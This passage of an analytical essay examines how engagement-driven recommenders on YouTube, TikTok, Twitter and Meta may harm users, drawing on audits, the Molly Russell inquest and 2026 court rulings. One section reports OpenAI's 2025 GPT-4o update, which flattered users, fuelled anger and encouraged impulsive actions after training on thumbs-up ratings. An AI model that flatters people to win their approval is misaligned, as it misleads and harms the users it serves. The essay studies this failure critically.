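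YouTube's engineer concedes that viewers may also be very satisfied with a false video, such as one claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore lets human evaluators' judgements of quality overrule both engagement and survey answers. This can protect people from false medical advice, but it replaces their stated preferences with the company's view of what is good for them.

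### Side effects of giving people what they ask for

Milli and colleagues tested what a feed based on stated preferences might contain. They scored the roughly 20 tweets each participant had judged (1 for yes, 0 for indifferent, −1 for no) and kept the ten with the highest scores. The new list was less partisan than Twitter's ranking and contained less anger and sadness and more happiness.

However, the survey-based ranking made timelines less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. Compared with the engagement ranking, it showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side, because people had asked for fewer attacks on themselves and didn't mind attacks on their opponents. Readers' feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between the two rankings.

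Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. A platform could search millions of posts for polite ones from the other party, which people might welcome. Many tweets had equal scores, so the researchers also tried breaking ties by ranking the less hostile tweet first instead of choosing at random. The resulting list contained much less hostility without showing people more from their own side.

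*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a 2025 study, let people choose which values their feed should promote. The order of posts in the feeds they designed did not correlate with the order in their engagement-ranked feeds. Such a feed would therefore be a real alternative, but according to Epstein it could do little more than echo people's tastes. Perhaps few people would use these controls. On most of the workshop's platforms, only a few percent of users had ever adjusted the ranking other than by following accounts.

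### The ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI ran into similar problems with its chatbot, ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding better responses, which it identifies by combining several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

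Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test. It looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of responses and how much they used the model, and the results were good. The test could hardly have corrected for flaws in the training signal, since both included thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI's automated evaluations also had good results, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

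Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the model because users liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

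The OpenAI case resembles the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot trained on ratings learned to encourage users' bad habits. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training on ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and has not published a test that separates their effects.

OpenAI recognised the problem within three days, with help from users' feedback, and began to withdraw the update on April 28. Flattery is easy to recognise in a single reply, but sleep lost to a long series of videos is harder to notice because each video is harmless. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on testers' concerns, even when the A/B results look good.

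## Outside audits of YouTube and TikTok

Researchers outside YouTube and TikTok can't see the companies' logs or ranking scores, so they study what the systems recommend. Some run artificial accounts and record the recommendations, while others ask real users to share their viewing histories.

### What scripted accounts and donated histories can show

A sock-puppet audit usually begins with a program playing chosen videos in a web browser to give an account a viewing history. The researchers then record what the platform recommends, often while the program follows a fixed rule, such as always playing the next suggestion. Because they control the history, they can run two sets of accounts that differ in only one factor and attribute any consistent difference in the recommendations to that factor.

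The method works because the same ambiguity that keeps the platform from recognizing an incapacitated viewer also keeps it from recognizing the researchers' programs. But the programs can't lose sleep or become depressed, and their viewing patterns may not match any real person's.

Donated viewing histories come from real people. TikTok users can download a file that lists the videos they have seen and when, and researchers estimate how long each video played from the gap before the next one. Because nobody assigned the viewing at random, a file that fills up with dieting videos doesn't show whether the feed created the person's interest or responded to it.

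Browsing panels, in which a research company collects the addresses of web pages that participants visit, record which YouTube videos people played but not what else YouTube had offered them (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*).

### Harmful recommendations on YouTube

For *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (2026), Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak ran 18,000 sock puppets on YouTube. Each puppet first watched about 100 videos for 30 seconds each. Depending on the group, none, a quarter or half of these videos contained physical harm, sexual content, or hate and harassment. Each puppet then picked one video in each of 30 rounds of recommendations, usually from near the top of the list. Half of the puppets used the homepage, and half used Up-Next, the queue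 of videos related to the one playing.

With no intervention, 8.48% of homepage recommendations in the last round were flagged as harmful, compared with 0.93% of those in Up-Next. Software judged each video by its title and description, and was right about 94% of the time in tests. Some of the 8.48% may be false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged 6% of harmless videos, a feed with nothing harmful in it would appear to be 6% harmful. Its false alarm rate must have been far lower in Up-Next, where it flagged under 1% of videos, but homepages contain a different mix of videos, so the rate there could be higher.

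The researchers also tested two ways for users to protect themselves without YouTube's help. Downranking moves the videos most likely to be harmful to the bottom of the list. Replacement swaps each flagged video for a randomly chosen harmless one. The table shows the percentage-point change in the harmful share of YouTube's own homepage recommendations from the start to the last round. The replacement figures are calculated from the reported gaps between the two methods.

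| Harmful share of the starting history | No intervention | Replacement | Downranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 25% | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 50% | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 |

These figures cover what YouTube offered before the tool rearranged it, so downranking changed later recommendations as well as hiding current ones. Replacement did worse, which is odd because it removes flagged videos altogether. Li and colleagues suggest that random substitutes add noise to the history YouTube uses to choose its next recommendations.

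They also conclude from the first row that YouTube may fail to protect even people who actively avoid harmful videos. But the puppets with clean histories weren't avoiding harmful videos. They chose by position, so they would play a violent video if it appeared near the top, and YouTube would record a view. The harmful share rose for these puppets but fell for those that had started with the most harmful histories. Both changes could occur because the starting history mattered less as each puppet watched more videos chosen by position, so the rise isn't evidence that the ranking favours harmful videos.

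YouTube users can also report that they dislike a recommendation. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), sock puppets watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right or atheist criticism of religion, and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. The topic never took up more than half of the homepage. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations on average, and worked better than disliking videos or deleting them from the history. None of the methods had much effect on the suggestions beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube, and 44% didn't know that the button existed. The button therefore provides the low-effort signal needed in Shirali's model, but only from users who know about it.

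### How watch time steers YouTube Shorts

In *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) varied only how long their program watched each video, to isolate the effect of watch time. The program started from each of 4,000 short videos about Russia, China, the war in Ukraine or the South China Sea dispute, and followed YouTube's recommendations for 50 steps. In one condition it skipped every video after 3 seconds. In the other it watched for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant a language model judged the title to be.

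The same language model scored all 400,000 recommendations from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (highly relevant). The averages below are the published totals divided by the 50 steps.

| Topic | Skipping after 3 seconds | Staying longer on relevant videos |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| China in general | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| War in Ukraine | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| South China Sea dispute | 0.10 | 0.12 |

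Watch time alone was enough to change YouTube's recommendations. An automated program played some videos about China without clicking or liking anything, and YouTube then recommended more videos about China. This is direct evidence from a live platform that watch time is treated as a sign of interest even when no person is watching.

Dagtas and colleagues call the result a rapid narrowing of content and a form of bias. The effect seems milder than that, because even the highest average relevance score was 0.32 out of 2, so most recommendations were off topic. A helpful recommender would also show more videos about China to someone who watches them to the end. The study measured the videos' relevance to a topic and didn't assess whether they were harmful.

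### TikTok feeds over days and months

In *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2026), Masood, Kannan and colleagues collected TikTok histories from 100 people, who saw an average of 332 videos a day. They used an AI model to turn the pictures and sound of 2.65 million videos into lists of numbers, then sorted the videos into 100 groups of similar ones, such as pets or people talking into microphones. Volunteers who saw one set of videos from a single group and another from different groups correctly picked out the single-group set 85% of the time.

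On a typical day, a user's feed included videos from about 52 groups, but the user spent half of their viewing time on just five. About four of those five dropped out of the top five by the next day. Over six months, a user's five most-watched groups took up only about a fifth of their viewing time.

The feeds followed past viewing less closely than many users believe. In the donated data, the ten videos after a like resembled the liked video less than the ten before it did, although people often assume that a like immediately brings more of the same. Masood and colleagues suggest that people tend to like something after a run of similar videos, or that TikTok becomes more exploratory after a like. In a separate test, participants browsed their own feeds for ten minutes and rated the content slightly higher when the session differed more from their past viewing.

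Over time, the recommended videos also had fewer likes, while people spent more time in the app. The researchers take this as a sign that TikTok was tailoring its feeds more closely to each person. Likes may have fallen partly because newer videos have had less time to collect them. People may have spent more time in the app because the videos suited them better, or because the videos were harder to stop watching, as in the models of Kleinberg and colleagues.

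This churn is only weak evidence against harmful rabbit holes, because the groups are based on what a video looks and sounds like. Someone preoccupied with losing weight could see the same message in a cooking video and then a gym video, and this would count as a change of group. The researchers also couldn't analyse about 30% of the videos in a typical history, in some cases because the videos had been deleted or made private. If TikTok removes harmful videos more often than others, the missing videos include a disproportionate share of the most harmful ones. None of the donors was under 18.

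Researchers can't easily ask at-risk teenagers to donate their histories, so campaign groups have run TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-olds interested in dieting or mental health, and investigators in New Mexico posed as children on Meta's platforms. Like other sock puppets, these accounts can't show how many real children behave this way. A study that Li and colleagues cite avoided this problem by comparing the TikTok feeds of people with eating disorders to those of healthy people. They describe the study as evidence that engaging with harmful content can make further harmful recommendations more likely. But people with eating disorders may also seek out such videos, so a difference between the groups can't by itself establish that the feed made anyone ill.

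### The dispute over YouTube rabbit holes

The longest-running argument about audits concerns politics. In this debate, a "rabbit hole" is a chain of recommendations that leads someone to steadily more extreme videos.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) examined 349 channels for paths from milder to more extreme content. It classed the alt-right, a loose part of the white supremacist movement, as extreme, and two neighbouring communities of controversial commentators as milder. Alt-right channels could be reached from the milder ones through YouTube's channel recommendations, but not through its video recommendations. The paper also tracked users through 72 million comments. Among those who had commented only on the milder channels in 2013–2015 and were still active in 2018, 18% were by then commenting on alt-right channels, compared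 with 7% of those who had started on ordinary media channels.

The comments are good evidence that people moved towards extreme channels, but not of why they did. The recommendations came from only three months of 2019 and didn't take anyone's viewing history into account. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that they couldn't make bold claims about the algorithm because of these shortcomings.

Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), in *How over is it?*, used a similar method to look for videos related to incels, an online community of men who blame women and society for their lack of sexual relationships. Starting from an unrelated video posted on Reddit, a program that followed recommendations at random had a 6.3% chance of reaching an incel-related video within five steps. After two such videos in a row, the chance of reaching another within three steps was 9.4%. These recommendations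 weren't personalised either.

A much larger audit trained 100,000 sock puppets on political videos, from very left-wing to very right-wing, then had them follow the up-next recommendations. The first version, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". The journal version, *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), found no meaningful increase in extremity. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average video moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing puppets and from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing.

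The journal version did find that a growing share of recommendations came from "problematic" channels as the puppets went on. The share never exceeded 2.5%, yet over 32% of puppets met at least one. These two figures sound as if they conflict, but small chances add up. If each of 20 recommendations has a 2.5% chance of being problematic, the chance of meeting at least one is:

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

The list of "problematic" channels included some that many people would not consider harmful. It contained channels that promote conspiracy theories and white nationalism, but also channels that earlier researchers had labelled religious conservative or socialist.

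Studies of real viewers reached a different conclusion. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, combined browsing records and surveys from 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already felt strong racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or reached them through links on other websites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels.

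### Separating the recommender from the viewer

Hosseinmardi and co-authors combined the two designs. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them viewers of far-right videos, and had four bots replay the first 60 videos of each history. One bot then continued with what the person had really watched next. The other three followed only recommendations, by playing the top suggestion or picking at random from the sidebar or the homepage. The difference in partisanship measures the person's own contribution:

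User's preference = partisanship of the real viewing − partisanship of the bot's viewing

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people, on average, watched videos further right than those watched by bots that followed YouTube's recommendations. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. For example, if a person's next 60 videos averaged 0.20 on a scale where higher means further right, and the bot's averaged 0.12, the person went 0.08 further right than the recommendations would have taken them. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

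This is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations typically pull people further right than they would go on their own. But the comparison doesn't show what people would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations. The real histories include videos that people found through the recommender, and months of recommendations may have formed the tastes that the formula counts as the user's own. The recommender also plays some part in what a person watches if it offers thirty videos and the person always picks the one extreme video.

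*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) explains how both sets of findings could be true. In its simulation, 600 users choose among items on five political topics, and the system recommends what similar users have chosen. When a user who starts with one far-right item picks at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rises from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. Users who choose according to their tastes never choose extreme items more often than they would from the full catalogue without a recommender. Random clicking leads to niche content that few people want, but bots click on it because they have no tastes. The result does not depend on politics, and the researchers note that harmless niche content, such as videos about Japanese carpentry, might show the same pattern. They tried only one set of parameters and offer the model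 as a possible explanation, not a realistic picture of YouTube.

YouTube also changed its recommendations in 2019, which by its own account cut the watch time of borderline videos and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Chen and co-authors mention this as a possible reason why they found no rabbit holes in 2020, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period since the changes. Nobody can rerun their experiment on the YouTube of 2016. The early fears may therefore have been justified when people first raised them. The audits from 2019 can't show whether they were, because they collected recommendations during the year of the changes or without personalisation.

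### What would establish specification gaming

An audit that finds a harmful video in a feed shows that the platform recommended it. To attribute harm to the system's objective, researchers would also have to show that the system ranked the video higher because of how viewers responded to it, and that the user was worse off as a result.

A click on a recommendation does not show that the recommendation caused the person to view the item. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. Similarly, a teenager who searches for extreme diets and then sees them in a feed may be in danger, but the search could explain both the recommendations and the viewing.

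Sock puppet accounts can test how a user's response to videos affects the feed. Suppose one set of accounts lingers on every dieting video and an otherwise identical set skips them. Dieting videos then make up 9% of the first group's feed and 2% of the second's. These percentages are invented, but the Shorts study used this method. In this example, lingering caused the difference of 7 percentage points, which is about 23 extra dieting videos a day for an account shown 332 videos a day.

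This would still leave the system's objective in doubt. A system that maximised watch time would show more dieting videos to someone who lingers on them, but so would one designed to serve people's interests, because lingering is a sign of interest. To tell the two apart, someone would have to run the same accounts under a different objective, such as predicted satisfaction, and compare the feeds, which only the platform can do directly.

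Evidence that users were worse off has to come from people. The audits described here measured topics, partisanship or categories of content, and the closest any of them came to measuring welfare was a rating of how good a ten-minute session had been. The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues went further by asking readers how tweets made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like them. The amplification model can't show whether users were worse off, because it defines a video's utility by how likely the user is to choose it. It therefore treats videos that make a person miserable as valuable to that person if they can't resist choosing them.

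Researchers could use bots and volunteers together to test whether lingering on certain videos brings more of them and whether those videos harm users. They would replay a volunteer's donated history through two bots, one that lingers wherever the volunteer did and one that skips the videos suspected of causing harm. Any videos that only the first bot received would be the result of lingering. A browser extension could then hide videos of that kind from a randomly chosen half of the volunteers for several months, while all the volunteers reported on their sleep and mood. If those with the altered feeds slept better, the videos recommended in response to their own behavior were probably disrupting their sleep.

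Such a study would be expensive, and like earlier browser-extension experiments, it would miss rare harm and viewing in phone apps. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, concludes that the recommender can lead people to such content, but that restricted access limits what outside researchers can establish about how this happens.

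## Deaths, company documents and court findings

Courts can call witnesses and demand records that outside researchers rarely get. At an inquest in north London in September 2022, executives from Pinterest and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, answered questions about the death of Molly Russell. She was 14 when she took her own life in November 2017.

### What Molly Russell's feeds contained

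Molly was doing well at school but had become depressed, and her depression had worsened into an illness. The Independent's *Molly Russell* reports that in her last six months she saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram, of which 2,100, or 13%, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. It also reports that on Pinterest she saved 469 images to a collection of mostly bleak material and 155 to a more hopeful one called "Stay Strong", and that Pinterest emailed her offers of "10 depression pins you might like" and "new ideas for you in depression".

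The Instagram figures count only posts that Molly responded to, so they don't show how much of the material the algorithm chose. But she responded to 11 or 12 of these posts a day in ways that normally count in a post's favour. Instagram had introduced personalised ranking the year before she died, according to *Molly's Inquest*, a day-by-day account by her family's charity, the Molly Rose Foundation.

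The emails show more clearly how Pinterest's software treated Molly's activity as an interest in depression and offered her more of the same, as it would for any other interest. It probably predicted accurately what she would look at, but nothing in the process identified the interest as a symptom. Pinterest's head of community operations conceded that the site had not been safe when Molly used it.

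In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* of October 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, wrote that the platforms' algorithms had sometimes resulted in "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which were "selected and provided without Molly requesting them". The NZ Herald reported that the binges came in the small hours, particularly towards the end of her life. Walker judged that binges on such content had probably harmed her, and that the material she viewed had likely "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

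That phrase sets a low threshold. It means the material made a real difference, of unspecified size, and it doesn't separate what the algorithm sent her from what she looked for. Walker was also troubled by the content itself, some of which romanticised self-harm, and by the lack of age checks. An English inquest cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, though her family said afterwards that technology platforms had been "formally held responsible for the death of a child".

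Clean Up the Internet, a campaign group, also goes further than the coroner. It argues that the algorithms had "correctly" identified this content as an effective way to hold Molly's attention, and that the platforms served her more of it for that reason. This reading of the evidence is plausible, and if it is right, her feed is a case of a system scoring well by harming its user. But Walker made no finding about what the systems were maximising, and nobody compared her feed with one a different objective would have produced.

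Meta's head of health and wellbeing, Elizabeth Lagone, told the inquest that many of the posts were a cry for help and that it was safe to let people express themselves, though she accepted that some had broken Instagram's rules. Her defence applies better to a single post than to many seen in one night. Writing about despair may help the writer, and reading one such post may do no harm, but a recommender also determines how many a reader sees in a row.

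### What company staff wrote

In the United States, families, school districts and states have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, and the plaintiffs' lawyers have obtained internal documents. The most quoted exchange comes from a 5,807-page court filing. Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs* reports that a senior researcher at Meta wrote "IG [Instagram] is a drug". A colleague replied: "LOL, I mean, all social media. We're basically pushers".

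The two employees were joking in a chat and had not measured anything, so their exchange is evidence of how some staff talked about the product, not of its effects on people. Lawyers for the school districts quote more substantial material in *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). One Meta document states that "Teens are hooked despite how it makes them feel", and a TikTok document reports that "compulsive usage correlates with a slew of negative mental effects". These are still short excerpts that the lawyers chose to help win their case, and a correlation doesn't establish whether the compulsive use or the negative effects came first.

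Two other sources describe documents that contain figures. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) lists a survey of Facebook users among Meta's unsealed papers. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes the rest. Judge Bryan Biedscheid wrote it after Meta had a chance to challenge the evidence at trial.

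| Date | Document | What Meta's staff reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Survey of 20,000 Facebook users in the US | 55% had a mild and 3.1% a severe "addiction" |
| May 2020 | Presentation on teenagers | Fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions and less time spent |
| August 2022 | Presentation on late-night use | 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a week showed signs of problematic use, and 7.4% used it when they were probably losing sleep |
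| June 2023 | Presentation on young people's well-being | Engagement especially drives the ranking of posts for teenagers |

The estimate about sleep matters because Meta's researchers had found a rough signal of harm just by looking at when teenagers used the app. A ranking system that maximises engagement does not use that signal.

The June 2023 remark bears most directly on the recommender because it concerns the ranking formula. According to the same presentation, teenagers had "worse integrity experiences than adults", where "integrity" is the industry's word for keeping harmful content and behaviour off a platform. This doesn't show that the formula's engagement terms caused the worse experiences.

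Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness for the state on social media algorithms, testified that Meta could have built the ranking differently by asking users more often what they value, giving more weight to safety and well-being, or measuring value over the long run. He had found that Meta instead commonly ran very short experiments, which miss slow harm.

### The experiment that Meta stopped

In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta's scientists and the survey company Nielsen studied what happens when people stop using Facebook for a week. People who stopped "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to Meta documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). According to the plaintiffs, Meta then called off further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative"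 about the company had tainted the findings.

According to HackerNoon's summary, *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*, Meta's public explanation is that the study's methods were flawed, but an employee privately insisted that the evidence was valid.

Meta's objection is partly reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook makes users miserable may expect to feel better without it. The published deactivation experiments have the same weakness. But Meta was better placed than anyone to address it. It could have changed the ranking for a random group without telling them which version they had, and then asked everyone how they felt. By stopping the research, it gave up the chance to test its explanation.

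Mercury adds only a little to the published experiments' evidence about harm, because it lasted a week and, like them, can't isolate the effect of the recommender. It is mainly useful as evidence of what Meta knew. The company had a causal result that pointed towards harm, and it neither published the result nor followed it up.

### Recommending children to adults

Instagram and Facebook recommend accounts as well as posts, and some of the New Mexico evidence concerns harm to the people whose accounts were recommended rather than to the users who received the recommendations. In June 2019 Meta's staff examined what Instagram recommended to adults they classed as groomers, and found that 26% of the recommended accounts belonged to teenagers. They also found that users who followed minors' accounts were recommended similar ones. In October 2020 an employee wrote that the feature "People You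 May Know" was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules.

Tech Oversight cites a 2022 internal audit that allegedly found Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in a single day.

Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests", whatever the interest is. The behavior he described is closer to specification gaming than most of the evidence from real platforms. The system was supposed to suggest accounts that a user would want to follow, and it did so when it suggested children's accounts to adults who were interested in children. Its predictions did not take the child's welfare into account. A penalty for unwelcome recommendations would not have helped, because the adult welcomed them.

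The 26% would be more informative alongside the figure for ordinary adults, since a large share of Instagram users are teenagers. The finding about people who follow minors' accounts doesn't have this weakness, because it links the recommendations to the user's own behaviour.

### Verdicts and a settlement

Courts decided several of the American lawsuits in 2026. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, and in June the judge refused a new trial.

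The New Mexico case reached a verdict on 24 March. Section 230, a federal law, forbids courts to treat a website as the publisher of its users' content, which makes American websites hard to sue over what people post on them. The New Mexico Department of Justice says in a briefing that the state "deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher". It sued over how the company designs and maintains its products and what it tells people about them.

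The jury decided only whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. To fix the number of violations, the jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each:

75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

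That figure measures deception. A company could owe the same amount for hiding the dangers of a product that had no recommender.

Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. On 6 August he ruled that it had, and that its platforms were a "substantial contributing factor" in the state's youth mental health crisis. He ordered the company to pay a further $567 million, bringing the total to nearly $942 million, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (2026). Meta says it will appeal, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. The order's safety measures last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

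Earlier in the year, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let two similar cases go forward. Its *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order* (2026) let a claim by Breathitt County School District proceed against Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. Its *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) let a group of states continue suing Meta. Such rulings mean only that a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs.

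On 26 August, during the trial but before a jury could decide the case, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, as PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports. Meta was willing to pay that much to avoid the risk of losing, but the settlement leaves the facts in dispute. The larger penalty in PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) comes from a separate case about privacy on Facebook, not feeds.

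### The statistics behind the New Mexico ruling

Zachary Ward, the state's expert in health statistics, made the most precise claims about harm. He estimated that 1 in 10 New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 has at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Among children with any mental health concern, he put the share at 21%. Together, the two figures imply that nearly half of all children in this age group have a mental health concern, whatever the cause.

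The 21% is an attributable share:

Attributable share = (cases observed − cases expected without social media) ÷ cases observed

If 480 of every 1,000 children have a concern and 380 would have had one anyway, the share attributed to social media is 100 ÷ 480, or 21%. Nobody can observe the 380, so Ward estimated what would have happened without social media from the medical literature and a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, adjusting for other differences between children that the survey recorded. If the survey missed something that makes children both unhappy and more likely to be online, such as conflict at home, and allowing for it raised the 380 to 430, the share would fall to 50 ÷ 480, or about 10%.

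The same doubt applies to the simpler comparisons in the ruling. High school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, but some of the heavier users may have used it that often because they were already depressed.

Three of Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harm, and a fourth criticized Ward's analysis. Meta also pointed to other influences on New Mexico's teenagers. A report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which was in evidence, lists gun violence, poverty and isolation among the proposed explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health.

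Biedscheid called the three experts' approach too restrictive. He preferred to weigh all the evidence together: trends over time, studies that follow the same teenagers for years, experiments in which people cut back, and doctors' experience. Combining these kinds of evidence helps because each has different weaknesses, so an error in one is unlikely to recur in all the others. He also said that none of the three experts regularly treats patients, but this is a weaker reason, because doctors see the children who are ill and not those who use Instagram every day and are fine.

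Part of the dispute concerns the word "addiction", though a teenager who sleeps too little because of an app is worse off whatever the term. Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist who runs an addiction clinic at Stanford, testified to "an explosion" of people seeking help for addiction to digital media. But a survey that classes 55% of Facebook's users as mildly addicted is probably counting a lot of ordinary habit as addiction. Biedscheid declined to choose between "addiction" and "problematic use", but found that features such as autoplay make the product very hard for many teenagers to put down.

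The legal standard for causation is also lower than the scientific one. Under New Mexico's standard, a cause need not be the only explanation for the harm, as long as it combines with others and is a significant link to the result. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* explains that the outcome was not affected by the crisis having many other causes, or by New Mexico's teenagers already being more vulnerable than most. A court can therefore hold Meta liable even when the size of its effect is very uncertain.

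Ward's estimates cover social media as a whole. In a 2024 survey of American teenagers, 73% used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. To connect the harm to Meta, Biedscheid relied partly on school staff and officials, who said Instagram caused them more trouble than any other platform. Much of that trouble was bullying, fighting and distraction in class, which can spread through classmates' messages and posts without a recommender.

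### What a finding about design proves

In these cases "design" covers notifications, autoplay, endless scrolling, public counts of likes, and recommendations. Biedscheid found that Meta had built features "to optimize engagement" and that they "were and are harmful to teenagers". The finding is stronger evidence than a leaked chat because both sides had called experts and questioned each other's witnesses. It supports the claim that a deployed product can do well by its company's measure while harming some of its users.

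A court's finding that an app caused harm does not show how much each feature contributed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a teenager loses an hour of sleep to an app, with 30 minutes due to notifications, 20 to autoplay and 10 to the ranking. A court could make the same finding if the ranking accounted for 50 minutes. A jury's verdict of negligence reveals even less about the separate features, because jurors don't publish their reasoning. Isolating the effect of the ranking would take an experiment that changes only the order of the posts, like those run on X with browser extensions.

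Biedscheid wrote that content recommendations "can create harmful feedback loops", but he gave no estimate of how often. He also reasoned that, even without Ward's percentages, more anxiety, depression and lost sleep would be the "highly probable result" of Meta's practices. That is a fair prediction given what the features are for, but experiments on real feeds have sometimes not shown effects that seemed just as likely.

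On the exploitation of children, he concluded that the most significant harm came from "algorithmically recommended connections" between adults and adolescents. Meta's own tests supported this conclusion, and he could state the remedy as a simple rule.

### Why the judge left the ranking of content alone

The order treats the features very differently.

| Feature | Order for users under 18 in New Mexico |
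|---|---|
| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, apart from messages from contacts and urgent alerts |
| Counts of likes | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Total time | At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram together |
| Recommended accounts | No minor's account recommended to an adult who isn't already connected to it |
| Autoplay and endless scrolling | No change |
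| Recommended content | No change |

The state had asked for more. It wanted a ban on autoplay during school and sleeping hours, according to KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026), and changes to the algorithms. Biedscheid found the algorithm proposals "vague and aspirational", with no objective way to tell whether Meta had complied. He also thought they would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

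Meta had argued that Section 230 barred the whole nuisance claim. Biedscheid rejected this because the state was suing over the platforms' design, not over other people's posts. He cited *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), among other precedents. That case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a dangerous challenge. The appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own "expressive activity", so Section 230, which covers other people's content, did not protect the company for them.

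If a ranking is the company's own speech, Section 230 may not cover it, but the First Amendment limits what a government can order the company to do with it. Biedscheid could therefore hold Meta liable for the effects of its design and still conclude that he couldn't order changes to the part that selects content.

The free-speech objection to such lawsuits is that endless scroll keeps people awake only because of the posts it shows, so a penalty for "design" may be a penalty for distributing lawful speech effectively. A company that fears such penalties might remove anything risky, including posts that help people talk about depression. The states can answer that a ban on nighttime notifications applies regardless of content, and that harm may come from watching a hundred videos in a row even if no single video is objectionable. This answer works well for notifications and time limits but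 less well for ranking, because a ranking formula exists to treat some posts differently from others.

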